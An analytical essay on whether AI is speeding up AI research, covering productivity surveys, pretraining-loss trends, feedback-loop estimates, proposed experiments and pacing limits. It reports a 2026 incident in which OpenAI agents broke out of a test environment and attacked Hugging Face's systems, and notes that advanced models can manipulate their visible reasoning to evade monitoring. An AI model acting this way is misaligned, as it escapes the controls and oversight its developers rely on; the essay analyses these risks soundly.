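Anthropic's own estimate, which is of the effect on research speed, is a little higher. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa adds that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*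 (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI is speeding up research across the industry, the effect should appear in OpenAI's records too. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for companies to pace AI development. OpenAI had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training.

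Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the number of options the model is in effect choosing between for each word fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

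Loss falls about as much in seven months at the new rate as it did in four years at the old one, which by this measure alone would look like an intelligence explosion. But the old rate is so close to zero that a small error in it changes the ratio a great deal. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year, the new rate would be only about four times as fast. METR gets a ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

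The old rate was low because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the long flat period also explains the steep fall. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

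In gw's account, people kept making ordinary research progress during those two years, but their results reached finished models only after OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems. The company then had enough unused computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for this, because outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be shown to be better.

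A delay can bend the curve like this even if research never speeds up. Suppose researchers find improvements that would lower loss by 0.05 a year, but no finished model uses them for three years. Loss stays flat for those three years, then drops by 0.15 when a model uses them all. Once the backlog is gone, loss falls by 0.05 a year again. The next year or two of results should therefore help distinguish a backlog from a lasting acceleration. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model that improves on GPT-6.2, so the rapid fall had not ended with GPT-6.2.

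Measurement error might also explain part of the flat period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens hold 5% more text on average, a model that predicts text as well as before has about 5% more loss per token, which would hide some real progress. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

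Anthropic's figures help test the backlog explanation, because its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. Kaplan (2026) released them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This fits gw's explanation, which predicts a weaker acceleration at the company without the flat period. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so some of the change may have another cause. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

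### Why loss and benchmark scores disagree

Neither the ECI nor METR's Capability Index changed pace in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, although a sudden improvement in pretraining should also raise benchmark scores.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed loss.

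On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that makes better use of the extra text can score higher even if its loss has barely changed. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from training after pretraining, including the move to reasoning models, and in 2026 its pretraining improved as well. If gains from reasoning slowed as gains from pretraining grew, benchmark scores could have stayed on the same trend.

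The main changes of pace came at different times.

| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI scores, mostly OpenAI's | Mid-to-late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.1 to 2.9 across analyses) |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times (4 to 10 across fits) |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | 2026 | Faster, but less clearly so |
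| ECI and METR's Capability Index | No change in early 2026 | The same |

If AI assistance were the main cause, we might expect the rise in OpenAI's benchmark scores to speed up again in 2026, because OpenAI has also come to rely heavily on coding agents. It has not, which supports nostalgebraist's view that each company benefited once from its own change in training. This evidence is not conclusive, because the effects of AI assistance might appear first in pretraining, as they may have at OpenAI.

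### Reported and measured productivity

If AI is speeding up AI research, it should make researchers more productive. Estimates of the increase range from less than twofold to twelvefold, and they tend to be smaller the closer they come to measuring useful research.

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in the code that each engineer merges per day almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

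Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. In a simple case where 1% more code adds a third of a per cent to research output, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

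In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI assistance. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI assistance helps Anthropic as much as if its technical employees could do four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

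A wider survey helps explain why such reports tend to be high. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. Suppose a researcher used to spend a week on one experiment. With AI, she finishes it in half a week and spends the rest of the week making interactive charts that would once have taken two weeks. She has done three weeks' worth of tasks in one, but if nobody much needed the charts, the value of her work has hardly changed.

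The answers about value may also be too high. METR could check public work by two of the seven people who reported the largest gains, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know the earlier research on this kind of error, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

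In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they needed by about 40 percentage points on average. People in the 2026 survey believed that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. An error as large as the developers' would account for all of that gain.

Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence about risk. In May 2026 METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence either way, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

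Trials now tend to underestimate how much AI helps. In February 2026 METR reported that its follow-up trial was missing the developers who expected most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. The true gain probably lies between what trials measure and what people report. For technical workers in general, a factor somewhat below two would have been a reasonable estimate in early 2026.

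If labour makes up a third of research effort, as in the September calibration's lower case, doubling everyone's productivity adds only about 26% to that effort. That increase is hard to reconcile with METR's guess about AI's role at Anthropic. Either the company's researchers gained far more than the people in the survey, which is possible with better models and six more months of practice, or AI also helps them get more out of their chips.

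### Counting discoveries

Counts of researchers' discoveries don't depend on benchmark scales or people's self-assessments. In the METR note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

Such counts have two problems. The number of security flaws found may rise because more people are looking, even if AI does nothing to help, and a count of algorithms gives a new training rule the same weight as a trivial saving. The contest to train a copy of GPT-2 partly avoids the second problem because it records how much time each improvement saves. By the spring, AI had made few contributions to the contest, and they were small.

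AI has since made much larger discoveries in mathematics. In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem about the geometry of spheres. Results like this are good evidence that AI can do original research, but we can infer little from them about AI development, where the slowest step may be a training run.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

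If AI had raised researchers' productivity only once, capability scores would now rise along a steeper but straight line, whereas if each gain in productivity were speeding up the next, the line would keep getting steeper. METR's data fit a single change of slope, but one year is too short to rule out gradual steepening. Anthropic was also hiring and adding computing power throughout, so even clear, continued steepening would not have shown that the productivity gains were sustaining themselves.

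The published figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. Suppose again that training compute supplied half of the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the other sources of progress would now supply about 0.68 times the old overall pace without AI's help. They supply 1.4 times that pace, so AI has roughly doubled their contribution. A loop with a gain below one multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − gain), so a doubling corresponds to a gain of 0.5. This assumes the loop has already settled down, which it probably hasn't.

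The Slack polls give another estimate. Staff put their own speed-up at fourfold in April and twelvefold in October, a threefold increase in six months. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores rise by 29 points a year, or about 14.5 in that time. Each point then added

ln(3) / 14.5 = 0.076

or about 8% to what people said they could do, roughly half of the 15% that the September calibration requires. That would make the loop gain about 0.5 as well. The two polls were informal and may not be comparable, and AECI points may differ slightly from ECI points, so the agreement could be luck. But staff usually overestimate their gains, and even their own figures leave the loop well below the threshold.

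Both estimates cover only the past year. If AI begins to take over the choice of experiments as well as the coding, the response could rise quickly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Such acceleration could still occur with a loop gain below one.

### How the forecasts have held up

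In METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts put the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029 at 20%. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, put it at 8%.

Whether this has already happened depends on the measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling more than three times as fast as before, but Anthropic's benchmark scores have not sped up that much, and the ECI's pace did not change in early 2026. The forecasts were about AI progress in general, so the fairest reading is that it hasn't happened yet, and the forecasts have three years left to run.

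The record so far should still raise both groups' estimates. Suppose a doubling of the pace at one leading company by late 2026 was four times as likely in a world heading for a threefold acceleration as in one that wasn't. Bayes' rule then raises the experts' estimate from 20% to 50% and the superforecasters' from 8% to 26%. The factor of four is only an illustration, and anyone who thinks reinforcement learning explains most of the doubling should use a smaller one.

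The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts much further. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the revision is not an independent sign of acceleration. Much of the case for it would disappear if Anthropic's speed-up was a late gain from reinforcement learning.

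## Experiments and disclosures that would test the loop

Anthropic and OpenAI hired people, bought chips and improved their AI at the same time, so their records can't show how much each input sped up research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that researchers have already learned most of what they can from such records and should start changing the inputs deliberately.

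Their own estimate for OpenAI illustrates the problem. From 2022 to 2025 the company's research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency in language models grew about threefold, which gives a return to research of 0.96 if researchers and experiments grow together. If only the number of AI researchers grows, and extra labour counts in proportion to its share of spending (about a third), the return is 0.32. Which figure applies depends on how well labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that contradict each other.

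### Teams with different amounts of labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour too. For example, every team could start from the same small model and have three months to reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

Small changes in the inputs would be almost useless as a test. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, doubling a team's labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 41% if it is one, and by 47% if it is 2.58. Ordinary differences between teams would hide gaps that small. Cutting compute to a hundredth of the usual amount would work much better and save money. The team would keep 2%, 10% or 35% of its research effort, respectively. A result near 35% would favour a software-only acceleration,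 because abundant AI labour could then make up for scarce chips. A result near 2% would mean that research effort soon reaches a ceiling unless compute also grows.

This test is affordable with small models. Human work in METR's GPT-2 experiment cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, so the work of 24 teams that each found a 20% improvement would cost about $1.2 million. But results from small models may be a poor guide to large ones, and Ho and Whitfill concede that few organisations have enough compute to repeat such tests at the scale of the largest training runs.

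Using AI agents instead of people would be cheaper, and an experimenter could give one team ten agents and another 10,000. But the agents might stall because they had found every improvement within their reach, rather than because they lacked compute. Giving the stalled agents more chips would help to settle this, since compute was the constraint if they started finding improvements again.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper test, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answer about doubling both shows how much work people duplicate. A manager who expects 1.5 times the progress implies a λ of about 0.6. At that λ, doubling the researchers alone would give 19%, 23% or 26% more progress under the three elasticities above, and hardly any manager could guess precisely enough to tell these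 apart. A survey could still reveal extreme cases, such as managers who expect no benefit from more researchers.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Researchers could take 50 improvements discovered with small models and test them with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the compute. If most of the gains survived, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Other experiments could vary the training data and the algorithms separately, as Dwarkesh did with very small models. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if better data explained most of the progress.

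A commenter on the essay would rather study what prevents AI from doing the research, such as its need for so much data and its difficulty in learning on the job. This work would help predict when AI can take over the research, but not whether progress would then accelerate.

### Trials of successive models

In the September calibration, each extra ECI point added roughly 9% to research effort, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of extra capability to measure this response properly. A company would give half of its researchers a newer model, leave the others with the older one, and compare how much research the two groups complete with the same chips.

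The trial would have to be large if the two models were close in ability. Suppose a typical project's result is about 1.6 times better or worse than the average for similar projects. If the models were one point apart, a company would need about 1,000 projects in each group to distinguish a 15% response from a 9% response by the usual statistical standards. If they were eight points apart, the difference would be eight times as large, and about 15 projects in each group would be enough. But comparing models that far apart could miss a recent rise in the response.

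Nobody in such a trial has to work without AI, so researchers would have less reason to hold back tasks than the developers in METR's trial did. The main drawback for the company is that half of its researchers wait longer for a better tool. The company also has to measure finished research, such as gains in efficiency, not just faster coding.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together. If mixed teams no longer did better than AI alone on a wide range of research tasks, AI would be close to the point at which the test of the hypothesis begins. They rate the comparison as moderately difficult to run, mainly because expert participants are expensive.

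### A rolling test of the feedback

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose a test that needs no experiment, only a series of capability measurements. They define the feedback elasticity as

p = % change in the speed of improvement / % change in capability

This is the total elasticity from the basic model, with capability in place of algorithmic efficiency. If p stays above one, growth keeps accelerating. To estimate p, an analyst takes a window of recent measurements, plots the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of the level, and fits a straight line. The slope is p. The analyst then moves the window forward and repeats the calculation.

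Under their decision rule, the evidence favours runaway growth only if

estimate − 1.645 × standard error > 1

when the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. An estimate of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.1 passes, since the left side is 1.14. With a standard error of 0.25 it fails, at 0.89.

Real data would rarely pass, even during a real acceleration. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent observations needed:

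m = 6.2 × (noise in log speed)² / [(p − 1)² × (spread of log capability)²]

The figure of 6.2 assumes an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration. If p is 1.3, the noise is 0.5, and the measured quantity rises 2.5-fold during the window (a spread of about 0.26), the test needs roughly 245 observations. A company that measured ten models in that window would have a 13% chance of detecting the acceleration. If the window were three times as long, with the same rate of growth, 27 observations would be enough, but p might change during it. OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss, one of the longest series any company has released, has only 13 models.

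The noise could easily be worse than that. The speed is calculated from the difference between neighbouring scores, so it includes the errors in both. Anthropic's scores have been rising by about 2.4 points a month, while the uncertainty range for a single score on the ECI can span six points. Some models would appear worse than their predecessors, giving a negative speed, for which the logarithm is undefined.

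Jafari and colleagues require two things to certify that no singularity is coming: a long run of failures to pass the test, and a ceiling on improvement calculated from power and bandwidth. But they use the same noisy series to estimate how the ceiling rises with capability, so the ceiling adds little independent reassurance.

Adding a constant to every capability score affects the test's result, contrary to the paper's claim. If a score grows exponentially, p is one. If ten points are added to every score, p becomes two at the moment when the original score is ten. Since the zero point of an index like the ECI is arbitrary, the test could give almost any answer. The test makes more sense for algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural zero, but an analyst would still have to allow for growth in chips and staff.

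### What companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would like companies to measure and share. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how they divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly to research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation, several of which would fill the same gaps. The table lists the most useful figures for estimating the loop gain.

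| Figure | What it helps to estimate | What would point towards self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Efficiency grows faster than research effort |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Response of capability to efficiency | Gains are as large in small runs as in big ones |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI | Growth of research effort, and its response to capability | A better model leads the company to spend a much larger share on running AI |
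| Number of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth of human labour | Progress speeds up while the number stays flat |
| Share of technical advances made by AI, and their size | Response of research effort to capability | AI makes large advances as well as small ones |
| How researchers spend their time | Remaining human bottlenecks | No type of work piles up for people to do |

None of these is enough by itself. For example, a company may spend a larger share of its budget on compute because AI is replacing researchers or because it wants to run bigger experiments.

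An estimate of the loop gain can depend heavily on one missing number, the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Suppose that in a year a company doubles its staff, increases its experimental compute 3.3-fold, and runs ten times as much AI on research. If staff take 30% of the budget, experiments 60% and running AI 10%, research effort grows about 3.2-fold. If running AI takes 30% and experiments only 40%, research effort grows fourfold. If efficiency triples over that year, the return to research is 0.95 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. But research effort responds three times as strongly to better AI in the second case, so the loop gain is about 2.5 times as high.

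Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the uses of compute, and compute's share of spending relatively easy to report. Tracking researchers' time takes more work, because a company has to install software and protect its employees' privacy.

Companies have begun to publish some of these measures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on productivity, AI's role in development and the resources it uses, and OpenAI on productivity, the speed of experiments and how often people have to help AI with a task. Neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits on automation.

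Companies have several reasons to withhold the rest. How a company uses its compute reveals its research strategy, and Anthropic also made its redactions to METR's report out of concern about competitors. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to publish flattering results more readily than weak ones. A finding that people working with AI do much better than AI alone could undermine the marketing of autonomous agents, while the opposite could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

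Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, and that governments publish industry totals. This would protect companies' secrets, but the totals, like the companies' combined revenue, could accelerate even if no single company's figures did. Outside evaluators who can see each company's figures would avoid this problem. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

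### Limits that would interrupt the test

These tests are easiest to interpret while companies improve their models as fast as they can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues for improving capabilities more slowly so that work on risks can keep up. If companies agreed to this, the capability curve would flatten, as it also would if the loop were weak. What the tests could still show would depend on what the agreement limited.

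OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, welcomes shared measures for pacing but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Algorithmic efficiency would still be measurable under such a limit. If a company reached the permitted loss with a third of the compute it had needed a year earlier, its efficiency would have tripled. It could use the savings to run more AI researchers, but not to pretrain better ones. The test would therefore cover the labour explosion but leave out much of the effect of greater intelligence, although reinforcement learning could still improve the models without breaking the limit.

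A limit on pre-training perplexity would also give companies a reason to manipulate the measurement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

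Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting compute instead. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and capabilities research would get no more than 15%. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if it began in January 2027. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters. This would test the importance of compute on a far larger scale than any researcher could pay for, and the test would be more informative if companies adopted the cap at different times and outsiders could compare them.

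If accurate, the disclosures would help analysts estimate the loop gain even without a cap. Dean and Larsen think that basic audits would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. Companies and auditors would also need to agree on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a definition that includes too much over one that includes too little. Such a definition would overstate the amount of research, but an analyst could still track its growth if the definition stayed the same.

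Anthropic has already adopted a different kind of limit. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

A waiting period lengthens the generation time. In the earlier example, one-month generations gave 130-fold growth a year. Adding 14 days to each would cut this to about 29-fold, and adding 90 days would cut it to 3.4-fold, not far above the historical rate. A strong loop could then look like ordinary progress on a chart of yearly growth. Analysts would have to compare each generation's gain with the previous one's, adjusting for any extra staff or chips.

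A complete pause would leave nothing to compare. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary ban on improving the capabilities of frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. Time under such a ban should not count towards any deadline for an explosion.

Small-model experiments might continue under most of the other limits, and a waiting period could make the trial of successive models easier to run. After the 14 days, Anthropic could give the new model to a random half of its research teams, have the other half wait two more weeks, and compare what the two groups achieve.

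## Research priorities if no explosion occurs

Evidence against an intelligence explosion would leave several possible futures, which call for different research. The spurt in this table is too small to count as an explosion.

| Future | What happens | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fast progress | Models keep improving at, say, twice the old pace | Safety researchers can study every generation, but have half as long for each |
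| A spurt that ends | Two or three years of progress in one year, then a slowdown | Problems pile up during the spurt, and people catch up with them afterwards |
| Narrow acceleration | AI races ahead in coding, mathematics and hacking but not in most other work | Cyber defence becomes urgent long before broad automation does |
| Plateau | New models are hardly better than old ones | Most of the value lies in making existing models reliable and useful |
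| Deliberate restraint | Companies or governments hold back progress that could go faster | The threat of an explosion remains, and researchers have gained time to prepare |

Mistaking a deliberate slowdown for a plateau would be harmful if the feedback loop of AI improving AI was still strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion once the slowdown ended. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on safety standards.

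Partial restraint may also slow research less than it seems to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company restricted its new Astra model to high-security research environments because of its possible hacking ability. Within a week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Other models' share rose, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so researchers had mostly moved their work instead of stopping it.

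### What safety research would lose and gain

Some safety work is valuable mainly because an explosion would leave no time for it later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years compressed into ten. It calculates that the Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and that President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. It concludes that people must make some arrangements beforehand, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions. If progress stays gradual, finishing this work by a particular date matters much less, although slow institutions still benefit from an early start.

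Plans to let AI do the safety research would lose value too. OpenAI is pursuing automated research partly because it could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years of perfectly divisible work. A hundred researchers whose output AI has doubled would need five years, while AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers would need less than four days. A company that postponed its own safety work because it expected that much AI labour would have lost years if AI only doubled its researchers' output.

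Research that learns from systems in use gains the most if no explosion occurs. Suppose safety researchers can repair half of a model's remaining known faults every three months. If a new generation arrives after a year, 6% of those faults remain, compared with 25% after six months and 79% after one month. Slower progress therefore makes the same researchers much more effective, provided they can find the faults.

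Some faults appear only once a system is in use. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. This input improved the tool's results on the test data but didn't help it predict cases nobody had noticed.

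Learning from experience works badly when a model hides its faults. Reading the reasoning a model writes while it works is one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. Research into other ways of monitoring models is therefore valuable with or without an explosion.

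Limits on what AI systems may do are useful in both cases too. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. Intelligence helps an agent choose what to test, but every test takes the same time. The chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is

b + (1 − b) × r

where b measures the agent's intelligence from 0 to 1, and r is the share of hypotheses that are productive. If r is 0.1, an agent with b at 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its tests, and one with b at 0.1 succeeds on 19%. The more intelligent agent is therefore only 4.8 times as fast, and its advantage can never exceed ninefold.

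In a simulation of fast, purely digital work, the more intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as the less intelligent one. Requiring authorisation for some steps cut its speed advantage to 2.8 times, because waiting for permission took up most of the time it would otherwise have saved. The simulation assumes that the agent cannot speed up tests or bypass authorisation, so it doesn't show that such checks would work in practice, but it suggests that checks are more useful when AI is capable than when it is mediocre.

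### How normal a gradual future would be

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known account of a future without an explosion. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from getting people to use those products. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, however fast its methods improve, so their argument doesn't depend on a weak feedback loop in AI research.

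In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is marketing something or stealing passwords, so email filters, secure browsers and staff training do more good than teaching it to refuse. They want policymakers to build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harm, and to reject nonproliferation, which restricts who may have powerful AI. In slides of the same title, Narayanan adds that governments should promote the spread of AI through the economy.

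Critics question the inference that AI is an ordinary technology if its effects are gradual. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI systems, a situation few people would call normal.

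Events in 2026 raise a more serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that a system has to prove itself in unimportant work before anyone trusts it with anything consequential. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, though nobody had decided to trust them with that access. Adoption can also be quick in some places. The typical OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. Hospitals may still take decades to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but this is little protection against accidents in the laboratories that develop it.

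Paul Christiano also expects gradual change, but much faster. His "slow takeoff" means the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano explains that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before very powerful AI exists. He thinks weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then. If so, researchers will get useful warnings from those systems, but will have to act on them while the world is already changing very fast.

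*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to take such growth seriously. The cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let AI research labour grow 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. Once AI labour was comparable to human labour, research could accelerate in many fields even if AI research did not speed itself up, though less in fields with slow experiments.

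The economy might not provide the early warning that Christiano expects, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until it was nearly transformative. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and AI output grows tenfold a year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440in the third. The first four-year doubling ends only about two months before the first one-year doubling. Safety researchers who waited for the economic statistics to change would have almost no time left, even though AI output had been growing at a constant rate.

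### Risks that do not need an explosion

If rapid self-improvement is unlikely, AI may be less of a threat to humanity's survival. This matters for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, because longtermists often use AI risk as a central example. Riley Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper draws this conclusion, but adds that doubts about the singularity hypothesis weaken the case for worrying about AI only as far as that case depends on the hypothesis, as the arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky largely do.

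Catastrophe could still occur without an intelligence explosion. As an invented example, suppose someone puts the chance of an explosion at 40%, and the chance of catastrophe at 20% if one happens and 5% if not. Their overall risk is 11%. If Thorstad persuades them that an explosion has only a 10% chance, the risk falls to 6.5%. The probability of an explosion has fallen by three-quarters, but the risk has fallen by less than half, and most of the remaining risk comes from futures without an explosion. Someone who thinks the risk without an explosion is negligible would lower their estimate much further.

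**Misuse** is a risk even without an intelligence explosion, because a model only has to be good enough to help an attacker, for example to break into a hospital's computers. Steady progress gives defenders more time, but that helps only if they use it, such as by using AI to help find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

**Concentrated power** would be a greater danger in an explosion, since even a small lead could become decisive. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a company one year ahead of its rivals has algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. In the earlier example of one-month generations, the same lead would mean a factor of 130. But companies can gain too much power without such a lead. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include a firm whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device, so one failure could cause catastrophic data loss.

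**Gradual loss of human influence** could result from many decisions that each seem sensible. A company might let AI draft its plans, then choose between them, and finally carry them out, because each change saves money. After ten years, its managers could still have the right to overrule the AI but no longer know enough to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, because badly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. That incentive protects people while the mistakes are visible and expensive, but less so when AI makes better decisions than its supervisors by the company's own measures.

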